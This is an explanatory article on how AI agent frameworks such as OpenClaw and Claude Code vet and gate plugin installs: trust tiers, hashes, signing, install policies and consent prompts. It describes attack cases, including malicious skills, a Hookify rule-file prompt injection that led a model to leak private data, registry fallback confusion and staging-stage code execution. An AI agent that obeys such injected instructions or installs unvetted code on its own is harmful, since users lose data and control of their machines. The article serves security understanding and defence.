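# Source Checks and Forced Acknowledgement When Installing Plugins into AI Agents

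## What is a plugin for an AI agent, and why does installing one amount to running a stranger's program?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. When the model outputs a request for a file, a web page or a shell command, the program opens the file, loads the page or runs the command. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to these tools. Most frameworks let users extend the agent with plugins written by other people, and many plugins contain code that runs on the user's machine. Some of this code is malicious, so framework developers have added two safeguards to the installation process. A source check classifies plugins as trusted or untrusted based on where they come from. A forced acknowledgement requires the user to confirm before installing code from an untrusted source.

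OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, under the name Warelay. A non-profit foundation now looks after it. Users mostly talk to it through messaging apps. A long-running process called the Gateway, on the user's computer or on a server, passes their messages to a language model and carries out the model's instructions. OpenClaw's maintainers describe an assistant that holds credentials, reads mail and runs commands on real computers, and they state that sandboxing is off by default. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, so in a default installation the agent's commands run without that limit.

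### The kinds of add-on

The plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 were more tightly controlled than most of today's add-ons. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they ran entirely on their providers' servers. The model could send only the kinds of request listed in a plugin's manifest, and every plugin was reviewed before it entered the store. OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024. Most add-ons now run on the user's side, though they differ in what runs and where.

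| Add-on | What runs | Where it runs | With whose privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code plugin | The plugin's own program code | In OpenClaw, inside the Gateway process | Those of the Gateway |
| Skill | Written instructions that the model follows, plus any scripts the agent starts | Instructions in the model's context; scripts on the machine or in a sandbox | Those of the agent's tools |
| Local MCP server | A program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol | In a process of its own | Usually those of the user's account |
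| Hook | Code that the framework triggers at an event, such as the start of a session | Inside the main process, or as a separate command | Those of the main process or the user |

Code plugins are the clearest example of running a stranger's program. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, a reference page for developers, says that native plugins (OpenClaw's name for code plugins) run in the same process as the Gateway, without a sandbox, and with the same level of trust as OpenClaw's core code. Operating systems grant permissions to a whole process, not to separate parts of the program inside it, so a plugin can read any file and open any connection that the Gateway can. The page describes a malicious native plugin as "equivalent to arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process".

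They kept to that position when it came up as a security matter. One function in OpenClaw lets plugins run operating-system commands. An advisory of 3 March 2026, which appears in GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), describes the issue as a clarification of the trust boundary. According to the advisory, plugins are trusted code, and trusted code may run commands.

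Claw Planet's *Plugin trust signals* (2026), a community guide to OpenClaw, describes MCP servers as separate processes that the Gateway communicates with. This separation keeps a server crash from taking down the Gateway, but it does little to protect the user's files, because a local server usually runs under the user's own account.

How much of the machine a skill can reach depends on the product running it, so nobody can tell from the skill alone. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with full local privileges under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since added optional isolation modes.

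Packaging further blurs these categories, since a single Claude Code plugin can install skills, hooks and MCP servers together, according to Anthropic's user guide. OpenClaw accepts bundles made for other agents, and its maintainers call these safer by default because OpenClaw treats them mostly as packs of content. But an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Install plugins* lists MCP servers among the supported bundle parts, so a bundle can still start a program.

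### From a typed name to running code

Suppose a user wants the agent to manage a calendar and types OpenClaw's install command, followed by a package name. OpenClaw first has to determine where to get the package. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Install plugins*, a name without a prefix now leads to ClawHub, the project's public registry, unless it is the short name of an official plugin. If ClawHub has no such package, the install stops. The earlier version of the page gave npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, as the default for such names. The same command could therefore fetch packages by different people before and after the change.

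The earliest check can happen at this stage, before anything has arrived on the machine. OpenClaw treats ClawHub and its own catalogue as trusted sources. It prints a warning and waits for confirmation if a package comes directly from npm, a git repository or a file on disk. This is an acknowledgement gate, a step that pauses an install until someone actively confirms it with a click, a typed phrase or a command-line flag. In OpenClaw, the `--force` flag gives that confirmation in advance.

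If the package comes from a community publisher on ClawHub, OpenClaw looks up the registry's trust record for that release before downloading anything. It stops the install if the verdict is blocking, but a "Review" verdict only produces a notice and the install continues. OpenClaw then downloads the archive and computes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. If the hash doesn't match the one ClawHub supplies, OpenClaw stops the install.

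Plugins usually rely on packages by other authors, known as dependencies. OpenClaw has npm fetch these into a private staging directory. An npm package can carry scripts that run during installation, which malware authors have long exploited, and OpenClaw turns those scripts off. A malicious dependency therefore cannot act while npm is copying it, but it will run later, when the plugin loads it. In Claude Code, a plugin can also name other plugins as dependencies. Anthropic notes that Claude Code installs and enables those too, and lists them in the message it prints when it has finished.

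While the files wait in staging, two more checks can run. The machine's administrator may have set an install policy, which returns "allow", "warn" or "block" for each package. OpenClaw may also ask for capability consent, which is approval of the powers the plugin requests. A refusal at this stage leaves any earlier installation unchanged. Otherwise, OpenClaw moves the files into place and usually enables the plugin.

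Enabling a plugin turns files on a disk into a running program. If the Gateway is running, it loads the plugin immediately; otherwise, it loads the plugin at the next start. OpenClaw can read the plugin's manifest without executing any of its code, but to use the plugin it must call the plugin's registration function, which starts the author's code. A cautious user can choose an option that installs a new plugin without enabling it. Once the plugin has loaded, no step of the install can undo what its code does, so removing the plugin does not recover a password it has already sent away. The earlier version of the install page advised users to "Treat plugin installs like running code".

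### Four questions that sound like one

Those checks answer different questions, and it is easy to hear a reassuring answer to one as an answer to all of them.

Provenance is where a plugin came from: its publisher, its source and the route by which it arrived. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone whose GitHub account is old enough may upload to the registry, so even an accurate publisher name may be only that of an account nobody has heard of. OpenClaw's list of plugins that may load can also be mistaken for a provenance check. It matches plugins by identifier alone, and the maintainers warn in OpenClaw's reference page that it does not verify where the code came from.

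Integrity means that the files that arrived are the files the publisher released. An integrity check usually compares hashes, as in the download step above. OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.1 could install archives from ClawHub without enforcing the integrity data. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this. Someone on an older version could know a plugin's source and still have no assurance that its files were the ones the publisher released.

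The capability question is what the plugin may do. On a phone, the operating system blocks an app from using the camera if the user has refused it access. But a native OpenClaw plugin runs unsandboxed, so the list of powers the user approves cannot stop the code from doing something else. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of the skill format, whose specification lets a skill declare capabilities but includes no enforcement.

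Safety means whether the plugin does harm, which is what the user actually wants to know. No mechanical test settles this, but scanners supply evidence. ClawHub shows results for skills from VirusTotal (a malware-scanning service), from its own scanner and from static analysis, which examines code without running it. But an install can go through with a warning when a scan is pending or outdated, and OpenClaw's maintainers caution that an installation does not prove that every scan finished.

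In an invented example, a developer called Mira Holt publishes a plugin, receipt-filer, under her real name. It finds receipts in the user's mail, converts foreign currencies at the day's rate and sorts everything by month. It does this well, but it also sends a copy of every receipt to a server Holt runs, because she sells data about what people buy.

The provenance check passes because Holt is who the listing says she is. The integrity check passes because the copying code was in the release she uploaded, so the hash covers it. The plugin requests access to mail and the network, which a harmless plugin with the same features would also need. Everything the user was told was true, but the plugin is still harmful, and only someone who read the code or watched the network traffic would have found out.

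### What an agent adds to an old problem

Most of this applies to any software package. Programmers have long dealt with registries where strangers publish code that runs under the user's account. An agent changes the problem in two ways, and the less familiar one is that an add-on can do damage through prose.

Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, give the example of a skill with a small script that lists files nobody has updated for over a year. The skill's written instructions tell the agent to remove any file that looks unused. A reviewer who reads the script will find nothing wrong with it, because the deletion happens when the model follows the written instructions. Which files it deletes depends on how it interprets "unused" each time, so the same skill may work properly on one run and delete an important file on another.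 Li and colleagues trace the weakness to the format, because a skill file consists of instructions, with no boundary between what the model should follow and what it should only read. In February 2026, attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign used at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to deliver password-stealing code.

Unlike a request typed to an agent, an installed skill also stays in effect after the task is done, until someone removes it. Wen and colleagues therefore call installation a standing authorisation, which covers future actions that the user may no longer expect. They built a classroom exercise around three skills with harmless scripts but risky instructions or settings, and taught it in two security-focused university courses. The students needed guidance to look past the code and ask what they would be allowing the agent to do. This is a teacher's observation from two small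 classes, and only eleven students returned both surveys, so it cannot establish how common this difficulty is. However, the students had already learned to review software for security flaws, unlike most users of agents.

The other change is that the agent can start an install itself. An agent with shell access can run the same install command a person would. OpenClaw has a setting that makes the agent ask for approval before it runs commands, but this too is off by default. People already publish skills for installing other skills. ClawHub's *Skill Safe Install* (2026) is the registry's scan report on one that gives an agent a procedure for vetting and installing them. On 10 March 2026 the scanner rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence, partly because it has a built-in list of trusted authors whose skills skip the risk review. The skill's author therefore decides whose code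 the agent installs without that review.

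## How do frameworks decide which plugin sources to trust?

Framework developers can't judge every plugin's code in advance, so they run fewer checks on plugins from some sources than from others. This applies to all of a framework's users, whereas the skill that skips its risk review for favoured authors does the same thing on a small scale. The sources that get fewer checks are mostly registries and catalogues, and authors can have their plugins checked less by publishing there.

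### OpenClaw's three tiers

OpenClaw's own team maintains the plugins in the top tier. The *Plugin inventory* divides them into core plugins, which come with the main package, and official external packages, which users download from ClawHub or npm. OpenClaw asks for neither source confirmation nor capability consent for this tier. It also doesn't check ClawHub's trust record when a user installs an official plugin directly.

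OpenClaw's current install page describes limits to these exemptions. An official plugin still needs separate permission to use online accounts, operating-system features and the agent's tools. OpenClaw also checks the trust record even for official plugins when a Claw installs them. A Claw is an experimental package that sets up a whole agent, including its plugins. A "Review" verdict during such an install needs its own acknowledgement.

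Community packages on ClawHub are the middle tier. OpenClaw consults the trust record, compares hashes and asks for capability consent, but it doesn't require the user to confirm the source.

All other packages belong to the bottom tier, including those from npm, git repositories, archives, folders on disk and other marketplaces. They need both source confirmation and capability consent. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list the recently added source confirmation among that version's improvements. In April, OpenClaw relied on a built-in scanner that stopped an install if it found critically dangerous code, according to *OpenClaw Plugins*, an AI consultancy's guide (Ridland, 2026). The flag that could override the scanner still exists but no longer does anything.

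Somewhat oddly, users have to answer a question about the source when they install from npm, where they have no ClawHub scan verdict to help them, but not when they install a community package from ClawHub, where they do get a verdict.

OpenClaw can also install plugins from marketplaces made for Claude Code, which it finds through the list Claude Code keeps on the machine. It puts these marketplaces in the bottom tier even if the user has already accepted them in Claude Code. If the marketplace is on GitHub or another git host, OpenClaw accepts only plugins stored in the marketplace's own repository. Ridland explains that this prevents a compromised marketplace from redirecting installs elsewhere. An attacker who can write to that repository can still change the plugins in it.

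### Why an official name is not enough

Suppose a developer copies OpenClaw's official Discord plugin into a folder, changes a few lines and loads it from there. The package is still called `@openclaw/discord`, but anyone can write that name in a file. If OpenClaw granted official status by name, a malware author could get it by using the same name.

OpenClaw decides whether a plugin is official by how its files arrived. A local copy needs capability consent even if it has an official plugin's name and its files are unmodified, and `--force` doesn't remove this requirement.

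This can cause problems for honest developers who use local copies of plugins. Some messaging channels need a trusted plugin for certain functions, such as a queue that preserves incoming messages across restarts. If OpenClaw finds a local copy instead, it records a refusal and leaves the channel blocked. To unblock it, the user has to install the official package from npm or ClawHub, remove the local override and restart the channel.

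### What a bare name resolves to

A bare name, with no source in front of it, doesn't identify any code until the installer looks it up. npm and ClawHub keep separate lists of names, so whoever sets the lookup order decides whose code the user gets.

OpenClaw's maintainers changed that order more than once in 2026. In the release notes for version 2026.3.22, they announced that the installer would look up bare names on ClawHub first and fall back to npm if ClawHub didn't have the package or the requested version. Ridland described the same order on 15 April and thought it sensible, because people submit packages to ClawHub specifically for OpenClaw, while an npm package might only happen to have a compatible name.

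OpenClaw then kept npm as the source for bare names "for the launch cutover", according to the notes for version 2026.5.2. A copy of the install page from 10 September still listed npm as the default, but it came from a second documentation site that may have been out of date. By 25 October, the main install page listed ClawHub as the default and ruled out any silent fallback to npm.

The fallback in the March version was the most dangerous of these arrangements. Say a developer publishes a plugin called meeting-notes only on ClawHub, and an attacker registers the same name on npm and uploads a version 2.1, which the real developer has never released. Most users still get the real plugin, but if someone asks for version 2.1, the installer doesn't find it on ClawHub and fetches the attacker's package from npm. If the developer takes the plugin down, everyone who tries to install it gets the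 attacker's package. Users who typed the right name may have no reason to suspect that the package came from someone else.

This problem is similar to dependency confusion, in which a build tool fetches a public package instead of a private one with the same name. In OpenClaw's case, the fallback also went from a registry that its maintainers now call trusted to one that they don't. OpenClaw only added a confirmation step for npm packages in version 2026.8.1, so the fallback had no such step in March and April. The code scanner was already in place, but it looks for dangerous code and can't detect that a package has the wrong author.

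Limiting what triggers a fallback can make it safer. The September copy of OpenClaw's install page described a fallback from npm to ClawHub for official plugins, which applied only when npm had no published version. If an integrity or trust check failed, the install stopped. Without that rule, an attacker who could corrupt a download from one registry could make the installer switch to the other.

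Ordinary packages no longer have a fallback, and a user who wants to install one from npm has to type `npm:` before its name. Some old instructions will fail with an error, but the user at least finds out that the source has changed.

The short names of official plugins are still somewhat ambiguous. Typing `diffs` on its own selects OpenClaw's official plugin of that name, but adding a version number selects whichever package is called `diffs` on ClawHub. OpenClaw's search results add `@latest` to the install command for a package without a publisher prefix, so that a user who copies the command doesn't get the official plugin by mistake.

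Claude Code avoids part of the problem because an install command normally includes the marketplace's name, as in `formatter@acme-tools`, but that name is only a label on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, a user can have only one marketplace under each name, and adding another with the same name replaces the first. The same install command then uses a different catalogue.

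### What the evidence of origin proves

**Publisher accounts.** An upload shows only that someone had access to the publisher's account. Before accepting or publishing a plugin in its directory, Anthropic also checks that the submitter's GitHub account can push changes to the plugin's repository. This makes it hard for a stranger to list someone else's project. It doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the maintainer's account, and it reveals little about who the maintainer is.

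An installer also has to keep track of which publisher's package the user chose. Two skills on ClawHub can have the same name, so without the publisher's identity, a user could review one person's skill and install another's. The 2026.8.1 release notes include a fix that keeps the selected publisher attached through review and installation.

A name prefix such as `@openclaw/` shows which account or organisation controls the names that begin with it in a registry. This applies only within that registry, and someone else can still register a prefix that looks similar.

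Anthropic reserves 16 marketplace names for its own use and blocks imitations such as `anthropic-plugins-v2`. Claude Code checks these names every time it loads a marketplace. Before version 2.1.205, a marketplace registered before its name became reserved would keep loading. The reserved names don't stop a marketplace from posing as another company.

The hash check on ClawHub downloads can catch a damaged archive or one altered in transit. For some older packages, OpenClaw checks each extracted file instead and rejects the package if any file is missing, changed or extra. But the hash and the file both come from the registry, so an attacker who controls the registry can replace them together. A matching hash also can't reveal malicious code in the author's own release.

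**Pinned commits.** Git identifies each saved state of a project, called a commit, by a hash of its contents and history, so pinning a plugin to a commit fixes its files. The files can still change if the plugin is pinned to a branch or a tag, because a branch moves with every new commit and a project's owner can move a tag.

A Claude Code marketplace can specify a branch or tag, a commit, or both for a plugin stored in git. If it specifies both, Claude Code uses the commit. But users can pin the catalogue that lists these commits only to a branch or tag, not to a commit of its own. The marketplace's owner can therefore replace a plugin's pinned commit with another one, and users will get the new code when they update.

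Other settings pin less than they appear to. If a Claude Code plugin has a version number, existing users don't receive an update until that number changes. But an author can change the files without changing the number, so a new user may get different code under the same version. OpenClaw will keep a plugin on a tag such as `@beta`, but the publisher decides which release that tag refers to. Its `--pin` option records an exact version but works only for npm packages.

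Even an exact commit covers only the files in the repository. Red Hat (2026) points out in a guide for Claude Code plugin maintainers that a plugin may connect to a remote MCP server. The server's owner can change what the server sends back without touching the plugin's repository, so there is no new commit to review.

Claude Code marketplace owners can pin a git plugin to a commit and attach a hash to a zip archive, though both are optional. The same guide therefore overstates the problem when it says the plugin system has no version pinning or content hashes. But if the owner leaves out the branch, tag and commit for a plugin on GitHub, a new user gets whatever is on the default branch that day, as Red Hat warns.

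**Signed catalogues.** A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this data. OpenClaw's 2026.8.1 release added signatures for marketplace feeds, the lists of plugins it downloads from a marketplace. OpenClaw checks the signature when it refreshes a feed and again when it reuses a saved copy.

A valid signature on a marketplace's plugin list shows that the keyholder issued the list, but not that the list is current or that anyone examined the plugins on it. An attacker could serve last month's list, with its genuine signature, to bring back a plugin that the marketplace has since removed. OpenClaw includes rollback protection against this kind of attack, and the protection continues when the marketplace changes its signing key.

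Red Hat also recommends Sigstore, a system for signing software with short-lived certificates tied to an identity. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, and npm supports it. A build record can show which repository and build process produced a package, so it could expose a package that a thief uploaded by hand with a stolen password. But a malicious author who builds the package from their own repository also gets a valid record. Red Hat sells a signing product based on the same approach, though it makes only modest claims about what the signatures prove.

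### Claude Code's marketplaces

Claude Code's tiers depend on the marketplace. Anthropic decides which plugins to include in the official marketplace. Claude Code adds this marketplace automatically when the user first starts an interactive session.

The community marketplace contains third-party plugins that have passed Anthropic's automated validation and safety screening. Its catalogue pins every plugin to a commit, so a developer can't swap in new code simply by changing the original repository. Users must add this marketplace themselves.

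Third-party marketplaces can come from any git repository, web address or local folder. Their owners decide how much checking to do, if any. Once a user has added a marketplace, its plugins appear alongside plugins from other marketplaces and install with the same command. Users therefore mainly decide whether to trust a source when they add the marketplace. A single command can both add a marketplace and install a plugin from it. Inside a session, this command prompts the user to confirm a new source, but Anthropic notes that the shell version doesn't.

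Automatic updates also differ by tier, and are on by default for the official marketplace and off for community and third-party ones. Users of the official marketplace get security fixes without doing anything, but they'd get a harmful update the same way. Community users are more likely to stay on an old version with a known flaw.

Anthropic's plugin directory, which supplies plugins for Claude's chat product and Claude Code, has a more detailed review process. Every new version goes through a security scan, and some findings send it to a human reviewer. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes. Anthropic can allow a plugin's later versions to go live automatically after passing the scan. If a new version of a published plugin fails, later versions must wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

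A plugin can fail this kind of scan if it "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". The invented receipt-filer plugin did this by copying its users' receipts to Mira Holt's server. Because this kind of scan examines what the code does with data, it could catch a plugin that had passed every check of its origin, but only if it recognised the copying in the code.

Curation doesn't guarantee that a plugin is safe either. Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, reads rule files from the user's project. Pluto Security found that it passed the contents of those files to the model through a channel meant for trusted system messages. Anyone who could place a rule file in a project could therefore influence the model of a Hookify user who opened that project. The researchers tried five such files with Claude Opus 4.6, and each time the model followed the instructions and leaked private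 data.

Anthropic closed the report as working as designed because it held that users accept a project's contents when they choose to trust its folder. That reasoning addresses the project, but the user had also installed a plugin from an official source, and installing from that source did not protect them from how the plugin handled other people's files.

Administrators can use Claude Code's `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting to limit which marketplaces are allowed. If they leave it unset, users can add any marketplace. An empty list blocks all of them, including Anthropic's, and a list with entries allows only those marketplaces. Claude Code checks the list before it contacts the network, both when a user adds a marketplace and when a plugin installs or updates. It therefore blocks updates from a disallowed marketplace even if the user added it before the restriction existed. Individual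 users can't override the setting.

The list covers whole marketplaces, so an administrator who allows a marketplace also allows the plugins in it, including those its owner adds later. An allowed marketplace can also offer plugins that install by running a command on the user's machine, unless the administrator blocks them with a separate setting.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview of a setting with the same name for VS Code and Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. The setting stops users from using a marketplace that their company hasn't approved. GitHub described it as removing the risk of users installing untrusted plugins, but whether the plugins in an approved marketplace deserve trust depends on how carefully the company and the marketplace's owner have reviewed them.

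| Source | Vetting | Signing and integrity | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: bundled and official plugins | OpenClaw's maintainers look after them | Hash check on ClawHub downloads | No source confirmation or capability consent |
| OpenClaw: community packages on ClawHub | Registry scans and moderation | Hash supplied by ClawHub | No source confirmation; capability consent required; blocked releases refused |
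| OpenClaw: npm, git, archives, local folders and other marketplaces | No ClawHub release check | Varies; git installs record the commit | Source confirmation and capability consent required |
| Claude Code: official marketplace | Anthropic curates it | No code signing, according to Red Hat | Added automatically; automatic updates on |
| Claude Code: community marketplace | Automated validation and safety screening | Every plugin pinned to a commit | User adds it; automatic updates off |
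| Claude Code: third-party marketplaces | Left to the owner | Optional commit pins and archive hashes | User adds it; automatic updates off |

### A trusted route and an unknown publisher

OpenClaw's maintainers write the official catalogue themselves, and they make no promises about arbitrary git repositories. ClawHub, the middle tier, is also a trusted source, but almost anyone with an established GitHub account can publish there, so trusting it requires an assumption that the other two tiers don't need.

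OpenClaw bases a plugin's trust tier on how the package reached the user and ignores the publisher's record. If a developer uploads identical files to ClawHub and npm, OpenClaw installs the ClawHub copy without asking about the source but warns about the npm copy. It also warns about an npm package from a company that has published reliable packages there for ten years, but not about a newcomer's package on ClawHub.

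ClawHub attaches an account name to each package, scans releases and can withdraw a bad one, but its responsibility for the code is limited. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page for the registry, researchers should report flaws in ClawHub's uploads, downloads or scanning to ClawHub, and flaws in a third-party plugin's own code to its publisher. Malicious listings go through a separate moderation process.

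Ridland recommends ClawHub over npm partly because, he says, the community scrutinizes ClawHub packages more. He offers no figures for this, and his company sells OpenClaw deployments. The claim may be true of popular plugins, but a new upload can reach its first users before anyone else has looked at it.

There is still a reasonable case for treating ClawHub differently. A scan of a particular release is probably better evidence than a user's guess based on a package name. OpenClaw also refuses any release that ClawHub has blocked, whereas a user could accept a confirmation prompt and install it anyway. If every ClawHub install produced a source warning, users would see the same message for nearly everything they installed.

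That case is strong for releases that ClawHub has scanned and found safe, and for those it has blocked. It is much weaker for a "Review" verdict, which means the registry has found something that may deserve a person's attention, yet OpenClaw prints a notice and continues. The user must still approve the plugin's capabilities if they haven't already, but OpenClaw doesn't prompt them to confirm that they trust the publisher.

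## How does a forced-acknowledgement gate work, step by step?

Installing a plugin from ClawHub doesn't trigger the question about its source, so this invented example uses a plugin from the bottom tier, which has to pass every gate. Ruben Aalto wants his agent to message him the times of high tide each morning, and he finds a plugin called tide-table in a stranger's git repository. He runs OpenClaw on a work laptop, where his company's administrator has set an install policy. At the command line he types `openclaw plugins install`, followed by `git:` and the repository's address. He couldn't have used the Control UI, OpenClaw's browser page for managing plugins, because it offers only official and ClawHub plugins.

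Ruben may have to answer up to three questions from OpenClaw before tide-table runs. Each can be answered in advance with its own flag, and OpenClaw's command reference, *Plugins CLI*, still listed all three flags in late November 2026.

| Gate | What OpenClaw asks Ruben | What counts as yes | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source warning | Whether to continue with an arbitrary source | Confirming at the prompt | `--force` |
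| Staging | Nothing | | |
| Install policy returns "allow" | Nothing | | |
| Install policy returns "warn" | Whether to install despite the warning | Typing the plugin's name | `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` |
| Install policy returns "block", or fails | Nothing; the install stops | No answer can lift it | None |
| Capability consent | Whether to accept the powers the plugin requests | Accepting the request | `--accept-capabilities` |
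| Enabling | Nothing, by default | | `--no-enable` skips this step |

### The source warning

OpenClaw first warns Ruben that tide-table comes from an arbitrary source and waits for his answer. It hasn't fetched the plugin yet, so the warning contains no information about the code. Ruben can judge the plugin only by its address and whatever he learns by opening the repository in a browser. If he declines, the install ends.

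Adding `--force` gives the same answer without the prompt. OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to add it only after reviewing the source, but the program cannot check that they did. When a script runs the install with nobody at the prompt, the flag is the only way past the warning.

The flag also lets a new install overwrite an existing one. This use is older, and an earlier version of OpenClaw's command reference lists it as the flag's only purpose. Combining the two uses was a questionable choice, because a user who only wants to replace a broken copy now also confirms the source. A script written to reinstall plugins likewise confirms every source it uses, even though its author wasn't thinking about confirming sources.

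`--force` doesn't bypass the other gates. It doesn't disable the install policy, approve a policy warning or accept capabilities. It also can't attach an existing install record to a different plugin. If the stranger later changes the plugin's identifier, Ruben can't use `--force` to install the renamed plugin under tide-table's record.

According to the September copy of OpenClaw's install page, ordinary updates of a plugin that OpenClaw already tracks don't need the confirmation again. So unless Ruben pinned tide-table to a commit, his answer also accepts the source of whatever the stranger publishes next. The install policy still runs again on each update.

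### Staging, and why nothing may run there

OpenClaw then clones the repository into a temporary directory and checks out a branch, tag or commit if Ruben named one. It handles tide-table much like a plugin in a local folder. It validates the manifest, has a package manager install the dependencies, and records the address and exact commit. Ruben doesn't have to answer anything during this stage.

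The later gates check the plugin's files, so OpenClaw has to download them from a stranger to the laptop before Ruben has finished deciding whether to install the plugin. Git and npm both process those files. If the files can make either tool start a program, that program could copy his passwords or rewrite the staged files before the policy check. If he then refused the install, OpenClaw would discard the plugin, but the attacker would still have any passwords the program had copied.

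OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind until version 2026.3.24. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35641* (2026), an attacker could include an npm settings file in a plugin that made npm run a program of their choice while installing dependencies in the staging directory. The record gives the flaw a severity of 8.4 out of 10. Turning off install scripts doesn't prevent this, because npm runs the program as one of its own tools, not as a package's script. The flaw affected installs of local plugins and hooks, where users may be less wary because the files are already on their disk.

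Even the address can be dangerous, because git may read text supplied by an outsider as one of its own command options. The 2026.8.1 release of OpenClaw includes a fix that blocks this attack, known as git option injection.

According to its May 2026 guide, *Plugins*, OpenClaw also runs package managers only during explicit installs, updates and repairs, so restarting the Gateway can't pull in new dependencies. For npm packages, it works out the exact version and hash before the install and compares them with npm's record afterwards. If they don't match, OpenClaw rolls the install back.

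### The install policy

This is the only gate where someone other than Ruben can make the decision. It is off by default, and when it is off, the install goes on to capability consent. OpenClaw's *Skills config* describes the policy as a program supplied by the operator, whoever is in charge of the machine. OpenClaw runs it on the staged files and passes it the plugin's name, its source and the location of the files. An administrator might block every plugin from a local folder, as OpenClaw's sample program does, or check the repository against a list the company keeps.

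An "allow" lets the install continue, and a "block" ends it. A "warn" leaves the decision to Ruben.

Suppose the program warns about tide-table because its repository is only two weeks old. OpenClaw prints the reason and any findings, then asks Ruben to type the plugin's name to install it anyway. Pressing Enter isn't enough. The maintainers don't explain why they chose a typed name, but it was probably to interrupt people who confirm prompts by reflex and make them look at which plugin they are approving. It's a small obstacle, since the name is on the screen. For plugins that users can install through the Control UI, they can get past the same kind of warning with one click on a button labelled "Install anyway".

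**The length limit.** The notice, including its title, reason, findings and advice on what to do next, must fit within 4,000 characters. If it's longer, OpenClaw stops the install before asking anything, and the administrator has to shorten the program's output. The reason and each finding can take up to 1,000 characters, so a reason and three findings of that length leave no room for the title and advice. A warning with more than 100 findings also stops the install.

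OpenClaw refuses an install when the warning is too long, because if it shortened the text, Ruben would be approving findings he had never seen. A malicious author could fill a plugin with trivial faults so that the serious one was cut from the end of the list. OpenClaw does shorten long output that comes with an "allow" or a "block", where nobody has to make a decision based on it.

**The second check.** After Ruben types the right name, OpenClaw runs the policy program again on the staged files before installing the plugin. The files may have changed while the prompt was open, or the administrator may have banned the repository. If the program now returns "block", his approval no longer counts.

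The `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` flag replaces the typed acknowledgement, though OpenClaw still repeats the check. The flag covers every warning the command produces, so a user who reads one warning and reruns the command with the flag may approve a second warning they haven't read.

The Control UI button is recent. According to the September copy of the install page, users couldn't approve a warning in the Control UI and had to repeat the install at the command line or get the policy changed to allow that request. OpenClaw still can't approve warnings itself during installs it starts automatically.

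None of the three flags lifts a "block". OpenClaw also blocks the install if the policy program crashes, returns a malformed answer or exceeds its time limit, which is ten seconds by default. It does the same if the administrator turns the policy on without supplying a valid program. This is called failing closed, and it means that one bug in the program can stop every install it covers. Administrators can test for such faults with `openclaw doctor --deep`, which runs the program on a made-up install.

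An acknowledgement protects Ruben only if he judges the plugin well, and an attacker may already have deceived him. A block doesn't depend on his judgement, but it does depend on who controls the machine. OpenClaw rejects a policy program if its file has an untrusted owner or loose permissions, which makes it harder for malware to substitute a program that always returns "allow". But the policy is an entry in OpenClaw's configuration, so anyone who can edit the configuration can turn the policy off. On a personal computer, the user and the operator are usually the same person, so users can usually remove the block they set for themselves.

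### Capability consent

If the second check passes, OpenClaw asks Ruben to accept the capabilities that tide-table requests. His earlier approval of the source doesn't cover these, because he might be willing to install a tide calendar from a stranger and still question why it needs to read his mail.

The `--accept-capabilities` flag accepts the request in advance. As with `--force`, OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to read the request before adding the flag. OpenClaw can reuse an acceptance from an earlier install if it is still valid, so a reinstall may not prompt the user again.

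According to the command reference, users can also pass the flag when they enable or reload a plugin. Those steps can also require consent, for example when a reload needs OpenClaw to record an approval the user hasn't yet given.

Ruben may catch a request that makes no sense for a tide calendar, but not a plugin that requests little and then does more, because consent doesn't limit what a native plugin does.

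### Enabling

OpenClaw normally installs and enables a plugin with the same command, so the capability question is the last one Ruben answers before the stranger's code can run. But if tide-table needs settings he hasn't supplied, such as the name of his harbour, OpenClaw installs it disabled and he has to enable it later. A reinstall also leaves tide-table off if he had switched it off in his configuration.

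He can also add `--no-enable` and examine the plugin before enabling it. The ordinary `inspect` command is safe for this because it reads the manifest and OpenClaw's records without loading the plugin's code. The `--runtime` option loads the code to show which tools and hooks it registers, so a wary user shouldn't use it before deciding.

OpenClaw keeps an allowlist and a denylist of plugins, and the two commands that can enable a plugin handle them differently. If either list rules a plugin out, `enable` refuses it before recording any consent, even with `--accept-capabilities`. The `install` command has a `--no-enable` option that stops it from adding the plugin to the allowlist or removing it from the denylist, which implies that an ordinary install can do both. If Ruben had put tide-table on the denylist last year and forgotten, installing it again might undo his decision without his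 noticing. An administrator who wants a ban to hold should put it in the install policy.

Enabling a plugin needs its own check, because a plugin can reach the machine without an install command. For example, a downloaded project may contain a plugin in its folder that no install gate has checked. OSV's *CVE-2026-43569* reports that before version 2026.4.9, OpenClaw could select and enable an untrusted plugin from such a folder during an unattended setup, without anyone's consent. OpenClaw's May guide lists plugins in these folders as disabled by default, so someone has to enable them explicitly.

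### From a printed warning to a stop

This sequence of gates took shape over several months in 2026, and the maintainers changed their minds about what should trigger a stop.

At the start of the year, OpenClaw relied on its built-in code scanner. OSV's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) records that before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw showed a warning when a scan failed but let the operator continue the install. The scan therefore failed open when OpenClaw had the least information about the plugin, and an attacker who could make the scan fail didn't have to hide malicious code from it. The record treats this behaviour as a vulnerability even though the warnings were visible. That seems right, because a warning that scrolls past while the install continues gives the user no real chance to act on it.

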